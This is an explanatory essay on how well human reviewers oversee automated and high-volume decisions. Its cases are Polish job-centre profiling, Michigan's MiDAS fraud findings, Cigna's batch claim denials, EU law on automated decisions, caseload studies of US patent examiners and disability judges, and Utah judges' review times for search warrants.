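The counsellors also had little time to think about the result. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. One short-staffed office held 60 to 70 interviews a day, at about seven minutes each. In December 2014 the national average was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

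However, the override rate probably understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose which answers to tick. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address. Another tactic was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring. A counsellor who has chosen answers to get the profile she wants has no reason to override it, so her decision will look like agreement with the computer.

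GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) similarly reports that many staff treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. If many of these people accepted nearly every profile anyway, they were probably complying with the system more than trusting it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, likewise concludes that how well staff oversee software depends on policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as the limits of human attention.

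It is also unclear how many profiles the counsellors should have changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. A counsellor could notice that a profile would deny someone useful training, but had no sound measure of "employment potential" to check the profile against. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on what personal data it used belonged in an act of parliament. The ruling did not depend on whether the counsellors' review had worked.

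### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan later rechecked its decisions, so there is better evidence on how many were wrong. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. The computer made many of the fraud findings without human involvement and referred other cases to investigators. The agency stopped fully automatic findings in August 2015.

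The agency then reviewed 62,784 penalty cases from those two years that people had not appealed. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the final results.

| | Decided by the computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

Many accounts, including a 2024 explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School, give an error rate of 93% for the automatic findings. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review covered 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final error rate of 85% is based on more cases.

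Cases handled by investigators had half the error rate of the others, but the comparison can't show that the investigators caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as also including contact with the claimant. People who answer letters may differ from people who don't, and hearing from the claimant might have prevented mistakes even if the investigator was careless.

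The review also covered only people the agency had penalised, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. If 85% of the accusations referred to investigators had been wrong at the start, as among the automatic cases, investigators would have had to clear about six in every seven innocent people, or roughly 62,000 cases, to bring that share down to 44%. That is nearly as many cases as the whole review covered. Investigators may have cleared many people, but their cases were probably also stronger to begin with.

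Partway through its review of fraud findings, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings with staff involvement, almost half, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage data was one reason for the errors, as 72% of those reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. Averaging can make an honest claimant look dishonest. For example, if someone earns $6,000 in January and then loses her job, spreading that total over the 13 weeks of the quarter gives about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefit in March.

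If an investigator accepted the averaged figure, everything in the file would have pointed to fraud. To spot the mistake, the investigator had to know how the agency had produced the figure or ask for the weekly payslips. Spending more time on the same file might have made little difference.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and people it had accused later won a separate $20 million settlement. The University of Michigan's Ford School says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

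Australia made a similar mistake with Robodebt, a scheme that spread people's annual income evenly over the year and then demanded repayment of benefits. It removed much of the checking staff had done before a demand went out. Staff were still formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but EDPS reports that many staff approved them without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued.

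### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

The investigators in Michigan handled cases individually, but in March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When they did not match, the claim was added to a batch of denials, which a doctor signed electronically all at once.

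ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Nobody can assess a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the average is probably the time taken to sign a batch divided by the number of claims in it.

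Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that the tool helped pay doctors faster for common procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. The review did not prevent treatment, but a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may have to pay the bill.

The report doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. A mismatch may mean that the patient's plan doesn't cover the test, or only that a clinic typed the wrong code. Appeals would reveal few of the mistakes, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. If the matching rules were accurate, most of the denials could have been correct even though nobody read the files.

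Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that the company had relied on an algorithm after promising them a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding what Cigna's doctors had done.

If ProPublica's account is right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for this, because signing claims in batches gave the doctors little chance or reason to check any of them. Teaching them about automation bias would presumably have changed nothing. Cigna would have had to give them fewer claims, or have the software pay the claims that no doctor had time to read.

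### Experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants

In all three cases, the computer's influence is mixed with that of time pressure, rules and managers. Experiments can remove those other influences and test whether people defer to an algorithm because it is an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts using a predicted score, which came from an algorithm for some and a human expert for others. They also saw evidence that contradicted the score.

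The first experiment had 605 participants. They were no more likely to follow the score when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and they often overrode it when other evidence contradicted it. The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a low score when it matched a negative stereotype about the teacher's group. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, was about as strong with advice from a human expert as with advice from the algorithm.

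The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and again found no general automation bias, but this time participants did not follow advice selectively. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. The evidence for the finding on stereotypes therefore comes mainly from ordinary citizens.

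The experiments show that people don't automatically obey a computer when they have the contradictory evidence in front of them, make only a few decisions, and can disagree without typing a justification or answering to a manager. They can't show what the same people would do with 60 interviews a day. Together with the field cases, they suggest that working conditions, more than any special faith in computers, explain why Polish counsellors accepted more than 99% of profiles.

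The comparison with a human expert also limits what the experiments can detect. People who deferred too readily to all advice would treat the algorithm and the expert alike, but they would still approve a machine's mistakes.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an agency's statistics. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 20 claims, ten from a majority group and ten from a minority, and an official corrects eight of the majority claims but only two of the minority ones. All ten of her overrides are correct, but eight of the ten people still wrongly refused belong to the minority. The agency would notice this only if it compared overrides between groups.

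A larger study of professionals also suggests that people are a poor safeguard against discrimination. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. Careful reading won't lead a reviewer to correct a machine's bias if she shares it or works for an organisation that benefits from it.

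### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that national law authorises and for people who give explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

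An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision and claiming that it was no longer "solely" automated. Under European regulators' guidance, token involvement is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. But officials can have that authority without using it, as happened with most profiles in Poland. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

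The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have got an explanation from neither organisation, since the lender might not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

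Under the judgment, it matters how often people override a score. An override rate of 0.58% would be good evidence that an organisation draws strongly on its software, but the court set no threshold. A low rate could also mean that the software is accurate, or that staff have shaped its inputs as the Polish counsellors did, so a court would need to know more about how the staff worked.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the review more directly. Its high-risk uses of AI include decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

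These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law places the duty on the provider, which is the wrong organisation, or at least only one of the two that matter. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and what happens to staff who disagree. A provider might technically comply with Article 14 by including a notice about automation bias, even if the deployer gave each official 300 files a day. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers share the duty.

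Enforcement would also be difficult. One mistaken approval can't show that the reviewer was biased, because anyone can make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court would probably rely on experts, who could examine the instructions staff received and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps would have been useful evidence at Cigna, but less useful in the case of a Michigan investigator who spent an hour on a file with a misleading wage figure. Courts also need to know what the right decision was, and people may disagree about that when it depends on fairness or legal judgement.

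Another gap is that the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people. Poland's points system might therefore have fallen outside Article 14, and Cigna describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool. Yet officials may find such software no easier to override than AI, and benefit claimants might have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not distinguish between the two.

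### Ben Green's criticism and the replies

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green has challenged the whole approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that called for some form of human oversight. Green first cites evidence that people do this job badly. They often fail to notice a machine's errors, and they frequently make the decision worse when they override it.

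Green then argues that ineffective oversight can itself do harm. An agency that couldn't justify letting a flawed algorithm decide alone may feel able to use it if an official signs each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, although its managers chose the software and set her workload. He proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

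Some scholars accept much of the evidence but would rather fix human oversight than stop relying on it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for keeping the legal duties and adding continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works. It agrees with Green that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that suit the role. The software let Polish counsellors change a profile, but they had little freedom to disagree with it. Robodebt staff could have stopped a notice, but their targets rewarded them for sending it. The conditions help explain why a particular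 arrangement failed, but they are less useful for predicting success because a reviewer who meets all four may still overlook a rare error.

The Michigan case gives some support to both Green and defenders of human review. Green could point out that 44% of the findings were wrong even with a person involved, and that testing the wage calculation better beforehand would have protected more people than any number of investigators. A defender of human review could reply that fully automatic findings were wrong almost twice as often. The two groups of cases differed too much to show how much the investigators helped, but it would be rash to conclude from the investigators' errors that the agency should have done without them.

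In practice, Green's proposal and the AI Act differ mainly on who has to prove whether human review works, and when. Green would require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors before it uses the software, whereas the AI Act lets it start once the required arrangements are in place, and someone else may later have to show that those arrangements failed. Green's test is feasible where cases have right answers. Michigan could have drawn a few hundred cases, checked the payslips and compared the results with its investigators' findings before it accused anyone. Poland could not have run such a test because it had no sound way to tell which profile was correct, which on Green's view would be a reason not to deploy the system at all.

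### Whether explanations help

Lawmakers and designers often hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the software explains its recommendations. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in an online experiment, published in June 2026 as *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

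On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in the 12 tasks, and from wrong to right 0.6 times. Explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer. In the researchers' statistical model, people who found the reasoning clearer followed fewer wrong recommendations when trust in the AI and views of who was responsible were held constant. But they also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with following more wrong recommendations. Overall, they switched from right to wrong slightly more often.

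The safest conclusion is that the explanations did not noticeably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The experiment doesn't prove that explanations do harm, because the participants who actually saw them made only a few more harmful switches than the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants answered questions about trust and responsibility after the tasks, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it. The AI was also wrong half the time, which makes the results a poor guide to how people use one that is usually right, and nobody in the experiment lost a benefit.

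A simple explanation can make wrong advice more harmful. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. A short reason may make a busy reader confident enough to stop checking.

Matschak and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement first and then justify any switch to the AI's answer. They didn't test this, but it would reverse the incentive in the Polish job centres, where people had to give a reason only if they disagreed with the computer. Requiring a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing would make the two take similar work, although reviewers in a hurry might paste in the same sentence each time.

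Explanations may be more useful to the person the decision affects. She has only one case to check, knows the facts, and has a strong reason to look for a mistake. A Michigan claimant told by letter that the agency had divided her quarterly wages by 13 could have replied with a payslip. The Polish system gave unemployed people no such chance, because counsellors were told to hide the possible answers from them and some people never learned which profile they had received.

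## Patent examiners and disability judges given less time per file

Polish counsellors and Michigan investigators had both a heavy workload and a computer's answer, so their records can't show the effect of workload alone. US patent examiners and disability judges also decide large numbers of applications, but in the studies below no machine recommended an answer. Some of these studies can isolate the effect of less time per file.

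### Promotions that cut examiners' hours

An inventor who applies for a US patent claims that the invention is new and not obvious. To check this, an examiner searches for prior art, which is earlier patents and publications that may describe the same invention or something close to it. The law presumes that the application is sound, so the examiner has to grant the patent unless they can explain in writing what is wrong with it. Granting it takes almost no explanation. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search, letters to the applicant and often an interview with the applicant's lawyer.

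The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through its pay grades. Each promotion cuts the time for an application by roughly 10–15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as she had at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades. The table gives the hours allowed in two technical fields and the rise in the approval rate since GS-7, in percentage points.

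| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in approval rate | Rise after allowing for years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
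| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Even the lower estimate of 10.3 points is large, given that examiners approved 68% of all applications. One junior examiner told consultants hired by the office that the job meant "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

Examiners also appeared to search less. On average, examiners rather than applicants had found 55% of the prior art listed on a patent, and that share was two to five percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. They also relied less on obviousness as a reason for rejection, which takes the longest to argue because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and show that a skilled person would have combined them.

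The extra patents seem to have been weaker than the rest. Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than patents from GS-7 examiners. The gap for the extra patents must be wider, because a GS-14 examiner would have granted most of her patents at GS-7 too. If a quarter of her patents were extra, their approval rate abroad would have to be about 28 points below that of the others to lower her average by seven. Foreign decisions are only a rough guide to a US patent's validity, because a patent rejected in Japan may still be valid in the US.

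### Why the patent study can show cause

Promotions at the Patent Office come close to changing only the time an examiner has for each application. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among the examiners in a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner gets much the same mix as before. Frakes and Wasserman found that two things an examiner can't influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed abroad, changed little from pay grade GS-11 upwards. If flawed applications are as common as before, the low-prevalence effect can't explain the rise in approvals.

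Examiners with the same years of service are often at different grades, so the effect of promotion can be separated from that of experience. Approval rates jumped at each promotion, then tended to drift down while examiners stayed at the new grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than five percentage points below where it had started. If examiners simply grew more lenient over time, it would have kept rising. Approval rates did not climb when examiners got pay rises within a grade, which came without any cut in time per application.

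In an earlier study, Lemley and Sampat found that experienced examiners approved more applications. Without records of promotions, they couldn't tell whether the cause was experience or having less time per application.

Weaker supervision could also explain part of the rise. Examiners can sign some decisions alone from the upper part of GS-13 and all of them at GS-14, so they may approve more because nobody checks. Approvals also rose at the lower grades, where formal supervision stays the same, but supervisors may relax informally. Frakes and Wasserman point out that obviousness rejections fell the most, as expected if examiners were short of time. But an examiner who wanted less work might also give up the most laborious rejections first. Their better argument is that supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then gradually tighten up again to produce the jumps and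 declines.

The patent study can rule out more alternative explanations than most field studies in medicine or benefits. In Ancker's study, clinicians may have received more reminders because they had dismissed earlier ones, rather than dismissing reminders because they received so many. The same problem would arise at the Patent Office if lenient examiners were promoted sooner, but the examiners who rose fastest were less inclined to grant patents.

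Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would cut the overall approval rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000–45,000 patents a year. The office would then have to hire more examiners or accept a longer queue. They calculate that savings on patent lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries, although this result depends on assumptions about the cost and frequency of litigation.

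### Disability judges with very high caseloads

Administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) hear appeals from people denied disability benefits. In 2007 the agency set each judge a goal of 500–700 cases a year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the SSA had not documented how it arrived at this goal.

Some judges closed far more cases than the goal. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012) reports that one judge closed 3,620 cases in fiscal year 2010, or about one every 33 minutes in a 2,000-hour working year. Judges approved 67% of claims on average that year, but individual rates ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%.

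Two members of Congress asked the Social Security Administration's (SSA) auditors to look into judges who decided cases very quickly and approved a very high share of them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 judges who had closed at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% of claims in two or more years between 2007 and 2013. The auditors randomly sampled 275 of these judges' approvals and thought that 216 had quality problems. The agency's quality division then rechecked those 216 and found 88 sound. It would have sent 108 back to the judge for a new decision and reversed only five outright.

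From this the auditors estimated that the judges should have denied 38 of the 275 claims. At that rate, these judges would have made about 24,900 mistaken awards across all their approvals, costing about $2 billion. The estimate is shaky because 29 of the 38 come from an assumption about how many of the returned cases the judges would have denied the second time. A comparison from a 2011 quality review is more informative. The agency sent back 32% of the approvals it sampled from the 44 judges, compared with 17% for judges in general.

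These judges' approvals were therefore worse than average, but the review can't show that haste was the reason, because the auditors had selected judges who were both fast and generous. A judge who believes nearly every claimant may work quickly because she sees little to investigate, in which case a smaller caseload would not make her stricter.

In fiscal year 2012, the agency began to cap the number of new cases it assigned to each judge, at 1,200 a year. It lowered the cap to 960 in 2013 and 840 in 2014, which allows nearly two and a half hours per case. The number of judges who met the auditors' criteria fell from 32 in 2009 to seven in 2013. The share of approvals with quality problems, among those the auditors reviewed, fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the caps, because the number of judges who met the criteria was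 already falling before the first cap. The agency was also monitoring judges more closely, and 18 of the 44 had left by October 2014.

By fiscal year 2023 the agency had neither a cap nor a minimum on cases per judge, and the average judge closed 301. Approval rates still ranged from 6% to 95% among judges with more than 200 cases, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Nine of the 12 judges with the highest rates decided fewer cases than the average for colleagues in their office, so a heavier load can't explain their high rates. In one office, one judge approved 91% of claims and another approved 21%.

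The auditors concluded that an extreme approval rate doesn't by itself show error, partly because the agency's Appeals Council had agreed with most of these judges' decisions. But claimants who win seldom have a reason to appeal, so the council's agreement is weak evidence that the approvals of a judge who refuses only one claim in 20 are correct.

### The judges' lawsuit and a better test

The judges' union went to court over the 2007 goal, which it called a quota. Before the goal took effect, 56% of judges decided fewer than 500 cases a year. The union argued that the pressure led judges to approve more claims, because a refusal has to survive an appeal and so takes longer to write. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017) supports the union's premise about refusals, reporting that they typically involve longer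 hearings and longer written decisions.

The appeals court ruled against the union. Posner (2015), writing for the court in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*, wrote that the judges who decided the most cases approved a higher share of them. He compared a judge under a quota to a poultry worker who bones each chicken less thoroughly when the conveyor belt speeds up. But he held that an unintended side effect of a genuine production target did not violate the judges' legal independence. He left open whether a much harsher rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, could violate claimants' constitutional right to a fair process.

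Legal News (2013) reported that the head of the agency had answered the union by noting that approval rates had fallen since he introduced the standards. That doesn't refute the union, because other things were changing too. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* attributes part of the fall to a training programme for judges that began in 2009.

Retirements provide a better test. Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, found that when a disability judge retired, the remaining judges decided about 5% more cases for six months. With the mix of cases held constant, their approval rate fell by 1%. By this estimate, 16,600 people in the sample did not get benefits they would otherwise have received. The union had predicted that extra work would make judges approve more claims.

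A 5% increase is small, and judges might respond differently if their caseload doubled. Still, the direction of the effect is surprising if refusals take more work. One possible explanation is that approvals need evidence, and a judge with less time to find missing records may have too little to support the claim. Hearing-office staff told the auditors in 2025 that a fuller medical file makes approval more likely. Another is that staff writers draft many of the decisions, so the judge doesn't do all the work of a long refusal. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

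### Checking a sample of veterans' appeals

An agency that can't give its judges more time may try to catch their mistakes by checking a sample of their work. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over US veterans' benefits, had a team of lawyers read a random 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so she could correct the draft before the board issued it. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied this programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases up to 2016.

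The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won a reversal. Because the study covered so many cases and they were selected at random, it is unlikely to have missed a substantial benefit. Ho and colleagues think the review failed because the board also used it to measure its own accuracy. Every error the team recorded would have lowered the board's score, so the team had a reason to overlook errors it could have corrected.

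The comparison measures only the direct effect of having a draft checked. If judges wrote all their opinions more carefully because the team might pick any of them, the checked and unchecked cases would improve together and the study wouldn't detect the improvement. GAO later reported that the board was still sampling draft decisions every month but had not fully assessed why the common errors occurred.

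*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) reports that US federal agencies decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined, and that many use procedures modelled on a court's. Hearings and written opinions are supposed to make decisions more accurate, but they may do little if judges have too many cases to use them properly.

### Whether judges tire within a day

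A judge might also become less careful over the course of a day. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous evidence for this, analysed more than 1,000 parole decisions by eight experienced Israeli judges. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings favouring the prisoner was about 65% at the start of a session, dropped gradually to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that the judges were mentally depleted and that the break restored them.

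The effect is suspiciously large. If tiredness or hunger could reduce approvals from two in three to almost none within hours, lawyers would presumably have noticed and fought over scheduling. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* adds that sessions varied in length, so the points at the end of the curve come from relatively few cases. On most days the rate didn't quite reach zero.

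The order of the cases was also not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), reported that the board usually heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of a session, and these prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2023) used simulations to show that favourable rulings could decline over a session even if judges never tired, because they took longer than refusals. Suppose a favourable ruling takes ten minutes and a refusal five, and the judge has seven minutes left before lunch. If she can guess which kind of case comes next, she will start a likely refusal but leave a promising application until after the break. The last ruling of the session will then nearly always be a refusal. The size of the drop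 among the Israeli judges is therefore a poor measure of fatigue, though they may still have been tired.

Later evidence on fatigue and hunger has not supported an effect of that size. In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer, and that higher courts reversed fewer of their decisions. Because Ramadan also has religious meaning, this is not a clean test of hunger. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in Swedish nurses who advise callers by telephone. The evidence for capping cases per year, though mostly from patents, is therefore better than the evidence for scheduling difficult cases before lunch.

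### The easiest decision to justify

Like doctors facing prescription warnings, people who decide applications in a hurry seem to favour the decision that takes the least work to justify. For a patent examiner this is approval, because a rejection requires a search and a written argument. For a parole judge it is probably refusal, because that leaves the prisoner where he is. The pattern reported among Israeli parole judges would fit this explanation, if any of it is real.

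How disability judges respond to having less time is harder to predict. Writing a refusal that will survive an appeal takes longer, but gathering enough evidence to approve a weak file also takes time. The union thought the work of writing refusals would matter more, but the retirements suggest that gathering evidence sometimes does.

Overworked judges may therefore approve too much or refuse too much, depending on which decision requires more written explanation. A judge with a few minutes for a warrant application will probably lean towards signing if only a refusal needs written reasons. If she had to write her own reasons for approving, and applications failed without them, the same pressure could lead her to refuse sound applications. This prediction goes beyond the patent study, which changed how much time examiners had but not how much explanation each decision required.

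## Utah judges and electronic search warrants

In Utah, approving a search warrant takes less work than refusing one. According to a judge in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, judges approve a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up, and refuse one by clicking a red thumbs-down and explaining the problem to the police officer. The state's electronic system records, to the second, when the judge opens each application and when she decides it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records in *Unwarranted Warrants* to study about 33,500 submissions to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They know of no other state that records when the judge opens the file.

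### What the judge reads

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to get a warrant for most searches of homes, and often for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers and for records held by phone and internet companies. To get one, an officer swears a written statement called an affidavit. In Utah, it names the officer and the suspected crime, and describes what the police want to search or seize. It then gives the officer's training and experience, in a passage nicknamed the "hero statement", and the facts of the case. The median approved affidavit is 979 words long, and roughly half of that is facts.

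The judge has to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable person would think a crime had probably taken place and the search would find evidence of it. The search also has to fit the evidence. For example, good reason to think a house contains a large stolen television doesn't justify looking in small drawers. Judges disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires. When 166 judges were asked in a 1982 survey to put a percentage on it, most answers fell between 30% and 60%, but some were as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

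Nobody argues against the application, because police don't warn the suspect, who could hide or destroy the evidence. In Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants* (2026), a podcast interview with the three researchers, de Figueiredo says people may never learn that the police obtained their records from a phone or email company. In Utah, the officer generally decides whether to ask a prosecutor to check the application before the judge sees it.

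The judge therefore depends on the officer to be honest and to mention facts that weaken the case. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a search. The judge had reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for Taylor's home, which allowed police to enter without knocking. More time might have helped the judge notice how little evidence supported a no-knock entry. But investigators later found that police had lied in the application, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues, and a judge can't detect a plausible lie by reading more slowly.

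### Three minutes

Utah introduced electronic warrants in 2008, partly because alcohol was disappearing from drivers' blood while officers travelled to find a judge. An officer now fills in a template, and the system alerts the judge on call by email or text. Judge James Blanch told the Tribune that he is on call for a week about every eight months and sets his ringtone to something like an air raid siren so he doesn't sleep through a request. On-call judges also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and first decisions on bail.

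The review time runs from when the judge opens the application until she refuses it or sends back a signed warrant. The system fills in most of the warrant with the officer's own words.

| Outcome | Submissions | Median time | Fastest tenth finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 0:57 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6:54 | 2:33 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6:32 | 0:30 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 0:57 |

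Refusing could in principle be quicker than approving, because a judge can stop reading once she finds something essential missing. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it, and slow down only if something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the recorded time also includes writing the reasons for a refusal, which may account for much of the extra four minutes. Refused applications may also have been longer or harder to judge, but nobody can check this because the state doesn't keep their text.

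Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, points out that these figures exclude withdrawn applications. Including them lowers the rates to 90% and 97%. Some withdrawals may have been refusals in effect, since half of the withdrawn applications had been open for more than six and a half minutes.

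The final approval rate also hides some of the judges' influence. About 10% of applications failed at the first attempt, and officers later got approval for roughly seven in ten of those. The judge's review worked if the officer added missing evidence after the refusal, but it achieved much less if the officer only reworded the request or waited for another judge. Both kinds of case count towards the 98%, and the records don't distinguish between them.

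### Whether longer applications take longer

If judges read applications in full, longer ones should take more time. Among approved applications, the correlation between word count and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

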